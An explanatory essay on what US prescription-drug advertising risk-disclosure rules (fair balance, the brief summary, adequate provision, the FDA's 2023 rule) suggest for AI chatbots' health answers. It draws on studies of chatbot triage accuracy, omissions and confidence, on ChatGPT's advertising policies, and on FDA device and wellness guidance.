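# What drug-advertising risk rules can teach about AI health information

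## Drug advertising rules and AI health answers: the background

In the United States, a company that advertises a prescription medicine must describe the medicine's risks along with its benefits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines, enforces this rule, and researchers have run experiments for decades on which ways of presenting the risks leave people better informed. Hundreds of millions of people now ask AI chatbots health questions, often about the same medicines. Congress wrote the drug rules for advertisers, but chatbots face the same practical problem of how to tell a lay person that something that may help can also do harm.

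### The terms

Direct-to-consumer (DTC) advertising promotes prescription drugs to the public rather than to clinicians. Among rich countries, only the United States and New Zealand permit it freely. Companies spent $6.58 billion on it in 2020, including $4.58 billion on television, according to the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023). That document sets out a rule on television and radio advertisements and explains the agency's reasons at length.

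The law requires drug advertisements to include a brief summary, which states the drug's side effects, contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug) and effectiveness. The regulations require this summary, despite its name, to cover every risk in the drug's approved labelling, the technical document written mainly for prescribers. In a magazine, the summary is usually a reprint of that document's risk sections.

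Fair balance requires an advertisement to present a drug's risks and effectiveness with comparable scope, depth and prominence. Layout affects this balance. In a Q&A for advertisers, the FDA described an example that printed the words "benefits" and "disadvantages" at the same point size. It judged them unbalanced because colour and contrast made "benefits" much easier to notice.

Television and radio advertisements must also include a major statement, which is an account of the drug's most important risks, such as the side effects read out in a commercial. They may omit the brief summary if they tell people where to find the full labelling, for instance on a website or through a free telephone number. This rule is called adequate provision.

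Regulators also look at an advertisement's net impression, which is the overall message it conveys. A commercial can leave viewers thinking a drug is harmless even if every sentence in it is true.

The FDA justified the 2023 rule partly on the grounds that advertisers have good business reasons to explain a drug's benefits clearly but none to explain its harms clearly, so they have to be required to do it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that patients frequently overestimate the benefits of medicines and underestimate the harms. Some people wrongly believe that companies are not allowed to advertise drugs with serious side effects, so they take a commercial as a sign that the drug is safe.

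### How the law developed

In 1962, Congress added section 502(n) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made the brief summary compulsory. The FDA's first regulations under that section, issued in 1963, required advertisers to put risk information close to their claims of effectiveness and give it the same relative prominence. At the time, companies advertised prescription drugs almost entirely to doctors, so the agency had in mind readers who could understand a word like "contraindication".

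In 1969 the FDA added rules for drug advertisements on television and radio, including a requirement to state major side effects and contraindications. Few advertisers needed these rules at the time, because drug companies didn't try advertising to the public until the early 1980s. In 1985 the agency confirmed that its existing regulations applied to those advertisements. This made television nearly unusable, because reading a full brief summary aloud would have taken longer than the commercial. Advertisers mostly kept to print or ran "reminder" spots that named a drug without saying what it was for.

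In August 1997, the FDA published draft guidance on how drug companies could meet the existing "adequate provision" rule within a minute of airtime. A broadcast advertisement could give a toll-free number and a web address, refer viewers to a print advertisement, and tell them to ask a doctor or pharmacist. The FDA made the guidance final in 1999. By 2007, companies were spending $2.87 billion a year on television advertising.

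In that year Congress amended section 502(n) to require that the major statement in television and radio advertisements appear in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The requirement took effect in March 2008, but the FDA did not propose standards for meeting it until 2010 and adopted them only in November 2023. The agency attributed much of the delay to emergencies, such as Ebola and Covid-19, that repeatedly drew staff away. The 2023 rule sets five standards for how the major statement must sound and look, but does not change what it must contain. Companies had until 20 November 2024 to comply.

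In September 2025, ten months after that deadline, President Trump ordered stricter regulation of drug advertising. The FDA announced a new enforcement campaign and said it would write a rule to end adequate provision for broadcast advertisements. Such a rule would undo the 1997 loosening and again make it difficult to fit the full risk information into a commercial.

### How many people ask AI systems about health

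More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 23 July. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 230 million in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and neither announcement defines a health question, so some of the increase may come from how and when the company counted.

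Independent surveys support the same conclusion, though. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. It also found that 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. Monthly users were more likely to be confident (69%), but a survey cannot show whether their confidence is justified.

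KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that in a March poll, about one in five of those who use AI for health cited affordability or access to care as a major reason. A clinician must agree to prescribe an advertised prescription drug before anyone can lawfully start it, but someone who turns to a chatbot because a doctor costs too much may act on its answer without such a check.

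### What people learned from the chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much these conversations help people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about medical problems that people might face at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a sensible person should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them up to two scenarios each. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.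 Each participant chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

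Some of the models' knowledge went unused because users left out information the models needed. This happened in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, and only some of those users supplied more later. A relevant condition still came up in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, which is about twice the share of users who went on to name one. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users finally listed, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

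A regulator of drug advertising would recognize that last failure, in which the right information was on the screen but the reader did not take it in. The FDA's stated aim for the major statement is that consumers "notice, attend to, and understand" the risks, because printing or speaking them does not guarantee that consumers will.

The trial is limited because its participants were acting out a scenario for a small payment, without the fear or physical symptoms of a real illness. Its data are also from August to October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

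OpenAI has reported improvements in its newer models. It asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and had other physicians compare their answers with the models'. The reviewers rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above the physicians' answers. OpenAI also reported that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the share itself, so the absolute size of the improvement is unknown.

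Tests of triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care, gave more mixed results. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure got a lot of attention, but Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from 64 responses to just four cases, each in 16 variants. They ran the original study's 60 basic cases through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 79% and 84% of the answers, depending on the test format, fell within the range that the original study accepted.

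The models under-rated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17% of responses when they had to follow the original exam-style format, and in 50% when they answered in ordinary prose. Every prose response counted as a failure advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring scale treated as too slow. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often current chatbots miss emergencies, but it would be just as wrong to conclude that they have stopped missing them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of patients' questions about breathing and lung disease, found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models, but all three still made major safety errors.

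There is also decent evidence that better design can recover information that users leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users among five versions of a symptom-checking agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before settling on a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were about 28% more accurate on average. All five versions used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gain came from how the agent questioned users.

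None of these newer studies measured what readers concluded from the answers, and simulated patients will not settle that either. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients outperformed the real ones, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people had done. The accuracy figures from 2024 are out of date, but these studies do not show whether the gap between giving a right answer and the reader understanding it has also closed.

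### Treatment risk and answer uncertainty

Two conversations from the trial show why "risk" needs to be split in two. The participants typed nearly the same description of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill quickly. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Suppose the dark-room reply had also recommended a painkiller and listed its side effects in plain words and large type. It would have met a high standard for disclosing treatment risk, the chance that a treatment, or going without it, harms the patient. But the reader would still have been lying at home with a bleed. The problem was answer uncertainty, the chance that what the AI system says is wrong, incomplete or unsuited to the person asking.

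The two do overlap. If the reply had added that a sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed and that waiting could be fatal, it would have disclosed a treatment risk (the risk of going without care) and might have protected the reader from the bad advice. But this works only if the system identifies the danger it would otherwise overlook.

Drug advertising law forbids false statements, and the FDA can check an advertisement's accuracy against the drug's approved labelling. Advertisers don't have to estimate the chance that their own advertisements are wrong. This works for treatment risks because companies study them in trials and document them before advertising begins. But no approved document lists an AI system's chance of error, which depends on the question, its wording, the model version and anything the user forgot to mention.

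A chatbot's manner is also little help in judging whether its answer is correct. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers had chatbots rate their confidence in their own judgements. The ratings were high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 in which a chatbot had mistaken an emergency for something less urgent. Marvin Kopka, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, said in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* that people without expertise have "no way to judge" whether an answer is correct.

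American regulators have spent six decades learning how to make drug advertisers disclose documented harms. It is far from clear that the same rules can address errors that neither a chatbot nor its reader has detected.

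## Who must disclose risks, and about which statements

Whether drug-advertising law requires a speaker to mention a medicine's risks depends on who the speaker is and what they say. Both are easy to establish for a drug company's commercial but much harder for a chatbot.

### Whom the drug rules bind

The duty to disclose risks falls on companies that make, pack or distribute prescription drugs. In its 2023 rule, the FDA used "firm" to mean these companies and all their representatives, both individuals and corporations. An advertising agency working for a manufacturer would count as a representative, and a doctor the manufacturer pays to promote its drug presumably would too.

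These rules don't cover a doctor who recommends the same drug to a patient on independent judgement, or a newspaper that writes about it. If a newspaper prints "this drug prevents strokes" in an article and leaves out the bleeding the drug can cause, that may be poor journalism, but it doesn't break any drug-advertising rule. If the manufacturer prints the same sentence in an advertisement, it must also give the risks.

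The rules also cover only prescription drugs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, oversees advertisements for nonprescription drugs, according to FDA's *Basics of Drug Ads*, a guide for the public. So when someone asks a chatbot about an ordinary painkiller or antihistamine, the prescription drug rules don't cover even the manufacturer's advertisements for it.

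### Which statements trigger the duty

A product claim advertisement names a drug and talks about its benefits. It must include the drug's most important risks.

A reminder advertisement names the drug but not its use, and needs no risk information because it makes no claim. The FDA doesn't allow a reminder for an asthma drug to show a drawing of lungs, for example, because the picture would indicate what the drug is for. Companies can't run reminders for certain drugs with a boxed warning, a special warning about serious risks in a drug's labelling.

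A help-seeking advertisement describes a disease and encourages people with the symptoms to see a doctor, without suggesting a particular drug. The FDA doesn't treat it as a drug advertisement and leaves its regulation to the FTC.

An advertiser chooses one of these forms before filming an ad, but a conversation can move from one to another. If a user describes wheezing at night and a chatbot replies that it could be asthma and that a doctor should check, the reply is help-seeking material. The user then asks what doctors usually prescribe, and the chatbot names an inhaler and explains what it does. If a drug company ran the chatbot, its duty to disclose risks would begin with this second reply.

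### Why the FDA singles out sellers

In 2023, the FDA reasoned that advertisers have a commercial motive to explain benefits more clearly than harms, and that drug advertisements influence health decisions, such as whether to make an appointment, ask about a drug, fill the prescription, start taking the drug and keep taking it. The agency cited surveys in which advertising affected whether people went to a doctor, including some people who decided not to go.

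The case depends on both the motive to flatter a product and the influence on health decisions. Sock manufacturers have that motive, but their buyers have little at stake. Newspapers influence health decisions, but they don't earn more when readers take a particular pill.

Chatbots easily meet the condition about influence. The FDA remarked that people see drug commercials whether or not they want the information. Chatbot users have asked for it, often when they have a decision to make. Whether a chatbot meets the condition about motive depends on who runs it and who pays for it.

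### A drug company's own chatbot

When a manufacturer puts a chatbot on its drug's website, the chatbot's statements are the manufacturer's own, even if a language model writes them, and the manufacturer gains from the prescriptions that follow. Current law applies to the manufacturer. *Rx Drug Promotion and the Clear, Conspicuous, and Neutral Final Rule* (Boyle, 2024), a presentation by an FDA regulatory counsel, explains that OPDP, the agency's drug promotion office, covers all kinds of promotional communications, including drug websites, webinars and email alerts.

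It is less clear how the company should comply. The FDA's *OPDP Regulatory Information*, the office's list of rules and guidance, had no title about AI or chatbots as of June 2026, and its draft guidances on internet and interactive promotion dated from 2014. The 2023 standards for presenting the major statement apply only to television and radio. A chatbot that talks to people by telephone might face a stricter rule than one that types, because the FDA groups telephone advertisements with broadcast ones, which need a spoken major statement.

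The system also depends on promotional text being fixed. Companies must send the FDA their promotional materials when they first use them, but a chatbot composes new material for each user. People will also ask it about off-label uses, which the FDA has not approved. Unlike a commercial, a company's chatbot must reply to such questions, even if only to refuse. The closest document on the office's list is a 2011 draft about responding to "unsolicited requests" for off-label information.

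### Sponsored messages in chat products

When an advertiser pays to place a message beside a chatbot's answer, the advertiser is the speaker and the AI company delivers the message. Drug law applies much as it does to a magazine advertisement, so a manufacturer that makes a product claim must disclose the drug's risks. The same should hold if the manufacturer pays to have its drug mentioned inside the answer, because that part of the answer would then be its advertisement. It is an open question whether the AI company would become the manufacturer's representative.

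For now, AI companies' own policies decide more than the law does. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promised that advertisements would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April the company dropped the blanket ban on advertisements in conversations about medical advice. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, ChatGPT still shows no advertisements in conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend, though a passing mention of such a condition does not necessarily rule them out. Advertisements must also look clearly different from ChatGPT's output.

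OpenAI decides case by case which health advertisers to accept in the United States, and generally prohibits health advertising elsewhere. The categories it will consider include dietary supplements, dental and vision services, medical tests, health insurance, hospitals and consumer medical devices, but not prescription drugs. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also bar illegal or regulated drugs from its shopping listings.

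The list does, however, include "disease awareness campaigns", another name for help-seeking advertising. If OpenAI approves a drug company's ad about an underdiagnosed kidney disease, and the ad names no drug, it needs no risk information. Someone who sees such an ad on television has to go elsewhere to learn about treatments, but a ChatGPT user can ask about them in the next message. If only one approved drug exists, the chatbot will probably name it. The drug company has made no product claim and OpenAI isn't selling the drug, so neither has a duty under drug-advertising law to mention its risks. The chatbot may well mention them anyway, but that depends on how OpenAI has built it.

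ChatGPT already shows advertisements with many health-related queries. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts on 23 July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that 28.69% of healthcare prompts returned an advertisement, slightly above the 25.94% for all categories. Because the prompts were commercial, the data can't show whether any advertisement appeared in a personal conversation about illness.

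Google's general advertising rules are more open to drug companies. Its *Healthcare and medicines* policy lets Google-certified manufacturers advertise prescription drugs in some locations. Google also runs advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. In a separate SE Ranking collection, they appeared with only 2.64% of healthcare queries, but that test used a different list of queries, so the two rates can't be fairly compared. It is also unclear from the figures whether any of the advertisements were for prescription drugs.

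### General chatbots and the device boundary

Drug-advertising law does not cover the company behind a general chatbot if nobody has paid for a particular answer. Like a newspaper, the company talks about drugs without making, packing or distributing them. It earns money from subscriptions or from advertisements near the answer, and the subscription costs the same whether or not the user takes the drug.

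Device law, by contrast, defines a medical device partly by its intended use. Software can qualify if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A kitchen scale, for example, doesn't become a medical device just because someone with diabetes weighs their meals on it.

In 2023, the law firm Mintz applied this test to chatbots in *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*. The FDA's regulations allow it to infer intent from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A company's knowledge that people use its product for a medical purpose is generally not enough on its own. Mintz therefore concluded that the FDA could not regulate a general chatbot as a device unless the company promoted or encouraged medical use.

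On that reading, the hundreds of millions of people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week don't make it a device. But Mintz presumed that the developers of the chatbots it discussed had not trained them specifically to handle medical questions. OpenAI has since launched a health feature and publicised how well its models compare with physicians, which looks a lot like encouraging people to ask about health. It is harder to tell whether these steps also show that OpenAI intends people to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and the FDA's latest guidance doesn't resolve this.

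The FDA revised two guidance documents on 6 January 2026. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

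One of the two, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. An app that tracks sleep trends is a typical example. Other software connects lifestyle with a chronic illness, such as an app that coaches breathing exercises to help people live well with migraine. It may still be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* sets out this distinction in a table.

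A chatbot that answers medical questions fits neither group comfortably. Under the guidance, a product is not a wellness product if its interface or functions include references to specific diseases, prompts to take specific clinical action, or treatment guidance. It may tell users that an evaluation by a professional could be helpful, so long as it doesn't name a disease. (The passage follows a discussion of devices that measure things like blood pressure, and the FDA's own migraine example names a disease, so it is debatable how widely the agency means this to apply.)

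A good reply to the person with the brain haemorrhage who was told to lie down in a dark room would have warned of a possible bleed and told them to call an ambulance. Taken literally, the passage would put a chatbot that gave this reply outside the wellness policy, because the reply names a disease and recommends clinical action. A vague remark that a professional's evaluation might help would have kept the chatbot within the policy. Leaving the policy doesn't by itself turn a chatbot into a device, since its intended use would still have to meet the definition, but a cautious company could easily conclude, wrongly, that its chatbot should give the vague reply.

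The second document covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps with decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The FDA replaced it within the month with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. *At the Counter*, a bulletin from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that the law exempts some of this software from device regulation, but only if it supports a healthcare provider who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Because patients are not healthcare providers, a company could need device review to offer them the same tool it offers their doctors without review.

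Neither document sets a policy for consumer chatbots, and the FDA is still gathering views on generative AI, the kind that composes text. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy change. One risk the FDA paper raises is uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market was using generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiplied.

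The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Business groups want to keep the current boundary between devices and other software. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition. The Chamber otherwise supported the paper's approach, which rates a product by how independently it acts and how much an incorrect output would matter. The second measure concerns answer uncertainty, which drug-advertising law largely doesn't address. If a health chatbot counts as a device, device law is better suited to address that uncertainty.

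### AI services that recommend or prescribe treatment

A service that chooses a treatment for a particular patient is easier to classify under device law, because its operator offers it for that purpose. The operator is the speaker, sometimes along with a supervising doctor.

If the operator charges a flat fee for a consultation, it earns the same whether it recommends a drug or rest and fluids. But if it also sells the drug, it has much the same motive as a manufacturer, and the drug-advertising rules might apply to its promotions too, provided it counts as a distributor or acts for the manufacturer. Its advice to an individual patient would still look more like a doctor's recommendation, which those rules don't cover.

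Device law may also have limits here. States license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts are concerned about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Utah has gone ahead with a pilot of AI prescribing.

The FDA could regulate an AI prescribing service but have no authority over the general model behind it. In a briefing for its digital health advisers, the agency noted that generative AI products may send queries to models that are not themselves medical devices. The same patient might also be using that model directly, outside the regulated service.

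### Do AI companies have an advertiser's incentives?

One argument for treating AI companies like advertisers is that they make more money when people use their chatbots more, through subscriptions and added space for advertisements. People return to a chatbot they trust, and they may prefer a confident, reassuring answer to one full of warnings.

Financial pressure makes this worse. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. The company announced its advertising test in January 2026, after The Information obtained internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of the year. OpenAI has revised its advertising policy seven times since March. Several revisions only clarified the policy, but the one in April allowed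 advertising in conversations about medical advice, barely two months after the company promised to keep advertisements away from health.

The reply is that an AI company does not sell the treatment, so it gains nothing by hiding a statin's side effects. It also has good reason to mention them, because bad advice can drive away users and lead to lawsuits.

Losing users and being sued are real penalties for bad advice, but they are weaker than they sound. Users can leave over a bad answer only if they recognise it as bad, and many people in KFF's poll doubted that they could. Mintz expected negligence claims to face difficulties over who owed a duty to whom, whether the user had reasonably relied on the answer, and whether the answer had caused the harm. Drug companies can also lose customers and face lawsuits when their products hurt people, but the FDA still didn't trust them to explain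 risks clearly without a rule.

Each side is mostly right about a different kind of risk. The reply works well for treatment risk, at least while sellers of treatments aren't paying the AI company. It works badly for answer uncertainty, because the AI company is selling the answer. A company that competes on accuracy has little commercial reason to tell a user that a particular answer may be wrong. OpenAI publicised the fall in its models' factual problems but not how many remained, as one would expect of a seller. Such motives don't prove that any chatbot overstates its reliability.

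Advertising also weakens the reply on treatment risk. OpenAI will consider advertisers of dietary supplements, so ChatGPT may tell someone that a supplement probably won't help them, directly above an advertisement for it. OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from answers and doesn't let advertisers see the chats, which removes the crudest forms of influence. But it would still earn money from a business that its answers can hurt. If it also accepted advertisements for prescription drugs, it would have the same conflict over the products for which Congress wrote the disclosure rules.

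The argument for a duty to disclose can also be based on what developers are able to learn about their products, whatever their motives. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and other healthcare providers have urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for these devices because, the groups argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The same reasoning extends to general chatbots. An AI company can test its model on thousands of medical questions and find where it tends to fail, which no patient and few doctors could do. A duty based on that knowledge would cover even a free chatbot with no advertisements. AI disclosure statutes already bind some companies that sell no drugs, but requiring such companies to warn people about their own chatbots' answers would raise First Amendment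 questions.

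## What a balanced answer has to contain

Section 202.1 of the FDA's prescription drug advertising regulations, *21 CFR Part 202*, sets out what a company must tell people about a medicine's risks in an advertisement. Paragraph (e)(5) sets a general test, and paragraphs (e)(6) and (e)(7) list 33 specific ways to fail it.

### The true statement

A drug advertisement must give a "true statement" about the drug's side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. It fails this requirement if it is false or misleading about any of them, or if it lacks fair balance. An advertisement that presents effectiveness in greater scope, depth or detail than the law requires must balance that with a true summary of the risks. An advertisement also fails if it omits material facts, meaning facts that matter given its claims or what could happen to someone who uses the drug as it suggests.

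An advertisement for a sleeping pill is false if it promises that the pill works for everybody. It lacks balance, even if every word is true, when it describes at length how users fall asleep, stay asleep and wake refreshed, then adds only that the pill "may cause side effects". An advertisement that gives equal space to better sleep and to dry mouth looks balanced, but if it never mentions that a few users have driven their cars while asleep, it leaves out the fact most likely to change a reader's mind.

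An advertisement passes the balance test if it covers risks in depth and detail comparable to its claims, so a company that says more about a drug's benefits also has to say more about its risks.

The requirement also applies to the whole advertisement. A true account of the risks in one part doesn't correct a misleading claim in another. By that standard, a chatbot that opens by calling a drug completely safe can't correct that claim with a paragraph of warnings at the end.

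### The listed ways to mislead

The regulation lists 20 practices that make an advertisement misleading and 13 more that may do so. Many of them concern how advertisers use evidence. An advertiser may not present a drug as safer, or as useful to a broader range of patients, than substantial evidence has shown. It may not selectively cite articles that report few side effects, treat results in animals as if they applied to patients, quote an expert's praise while ignoring that expert's later doubts, or cite references that don't support its claim.

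An advertisement may mislead if it calls a result statistically significant when nobody has shown that it matters clinically, or if it repeats the benefits so often that the risks lose emphasis. An advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as older people or people with depression, may also mislead if it doesn't emphasise the significant risks that especially affect that group.

A chatbot can do nearly all of these things even though it has nothing to sell. It might describe a mouse study as if it were a human trial, or cite a source unrelated to the claim. The list is therefore a decent guide for reviewing AI answers, even where it has no legal force.

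### How reviewers judge the net impression

The FDA's *Presenting Risk Information in Prescription Drug and Medical Device Promotion* (2009) gives the fullest explanation of how the agency applies these rules. As of March 2026, the FDA still listed it as a draft containing non-binding recommendations.

FDA reviewers start with how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the whole piece. They allow for more than one reasonable reading. The FDA quotes a Federal Trade Commission policy that if a seller's words have two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

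The draft gives an example of how true sentences can mislead. A drug's labelling has a boxed warning about life-threatening fevers and reports that 55% of patients become dizzy. The advertisement mentions that adverse events "include fevers" and that "some patients experienced dizziness". A reader would imagine a mild fever and an occasional dizzy spell. The FDA would accept "life-threatening fevers" and "more than half of patients".

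The order of sentences can mislead too. If an advertisement warns against drinking alcohol with a drug and then lists drowsiness and nausea, people may think they'll get those side effects only if they drink. An opening such as "Like all medicines, Drug X has some side effects" can also make the risks that follow sound routine.

A short list that mentions only minor side effects can reassure people more than it should. The FDA reasons that people expect drug advertisements to include the important risks, so when they see some risks, they assume they have seen all the significant ones. People may well read a chatbot's list the same way, though the FDA's argument depends on what they expect from advertisements.

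The FDA considers a fact material if it would influence a reasonable person's understanding of what the product does, whether it is appropriate for them, or whether they would accept its risks and burdens. The most serious risks in the labelling are generally material, even when an ad's claims are modest. But an ad doesn't have to list equal numbers of benefits and risks, because the number of risks varies by drug.

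All this leaves a lot to judgement. A reviewer can catch a misleading advertisement that would pass any mechanical test, but two reviewers might disagree about the same advertisement. Researchers who want to compare hundreds of advertisements, or thousands of AI answers, need something they can count.

### Counting facts in banner advertisements

In *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements*, Adams (2016) counted the benefits and risks presented in 68 different banner advertisements for prescription drugs. Adams collected the advertisements by recording 20 popular health sites, news sites and web portals three times a day over a month in 2011. A "benefit fact" was any purported good outcome of taking the drug, and a "risk fact" was any possible bad one.

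The banners contained 1,307 risk facts and 182 benefit facts, or about seven risks for every benefit. Judged by that ratio alone, drug companies would seem to be discouraging people from using their products.

But 1,292 of the risk facts were in a small scrolling box inside the banner. Users had to scroll through the box themselves in just over half of the banners, and in the rest it scrolled automatically, at a speed Adams describes as rapid. The main part of the banners, visible without scrolling, contained 121 benefit facts and only 15 risk facts. Although the advertisements had seven risks per benefit overall, they had eight benefits per risk where people were most likely to look.

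In 2009 the FDA wrote to GlaxoSmithKline to object to this design in five banners for Treximet, a migraine drug. The banners gave most of their space to the drug's effectiveness and put the risks in a small area that scrolled automatically. Adams found that similar designs were still common in 2011.

The choice of measure also seems to have affected earlier research. Adams notes that researchers who counted statements were more likely to conclude that drug advertisements were balanced than those who examined how the advertisements presented those statements. In one study of presentation, television viewers got a third less time to absorb the risks than the benefits.

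Counting by location solves only part of the problem. Under Adams's definitions, a heart attack and a dry mouth each count as one risk fact, so an advertisement could improve its score by leaving out the heart attack and adding two minor side effects. The count also doesn't show whether a risk applies to the reader.

The counts were also partly subjective. A second researcher independently coded a quarter of the banners, and the two researchers agreed only moderately about risk and benefit facts. Their kappa scores were between 0.55 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This disagreement hardly weakens the main finding, because the gap between the scrolling box and the rest of the banner is so large. It would matter much more in a comparison of two chatbots whose answers differed by one or two facts.

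### What audits of AI answers have found

The most widely reported audit of chatbots' health answers appeared in the journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to a statement from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group (*Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*), they called an answer problematic if a lay person who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with ineffective treatment or come to harm. They scored the answers for accuracy and completeness, and looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

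CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% that the raters judged highly problematic. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The answers sounded confident and had few caveats, and the chatbots refused only two questions.

These figures may overstate how often problems occur, as the researchers acknowledged, because they designed their questions to push chatbots towards bad advice. The models were also old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists Gemini 2.0, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022, among the versions tested. Because "problematic" covers several faults, the headline figure doesn't separate wrong answers from accurate ones that left out a risk.

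Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, separated those faults. They asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini about the precautions, storage, side effects and interactions of 20 cancer drugs that patients take by mouth at home. They asked each question three times, in June 2024, and compared the answers with fact sheets that a German cancer centre uses in routine care.

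Copilot's and Gemini's statements were nearly always right, with a median accuracy of 100% for both. But Copilot's median answer covered only 61.1% of the relevant points on the fact sheets, and Gemini's covered 73.8%. Answers to the question about precautions had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average completeness. Both chatbots typically made slightly more statements per answer than the fact sheets did, but some of those statements were about other things, so brevity doesn't explain the gaps.

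These chatbots would have scored very well on precautions in an accuracy test, but a patient relying on them could still have missed an important one. The study can't show how serious the omissions were, because it counted every point on the fact sheet equally.

Newer studies suggest that omissions are a bigger problem than false statements, at least in clinical tests. *BMJ Open*'s audit mixed the two, but *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what an answer leaves out separately from the harm in what it says. All six models did worse on omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission harm and 0.09 for harmful statements, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. Opus, one of the six models, produced the scores and had the lowest omission score, so the ranking is less reliable than the general pattern.

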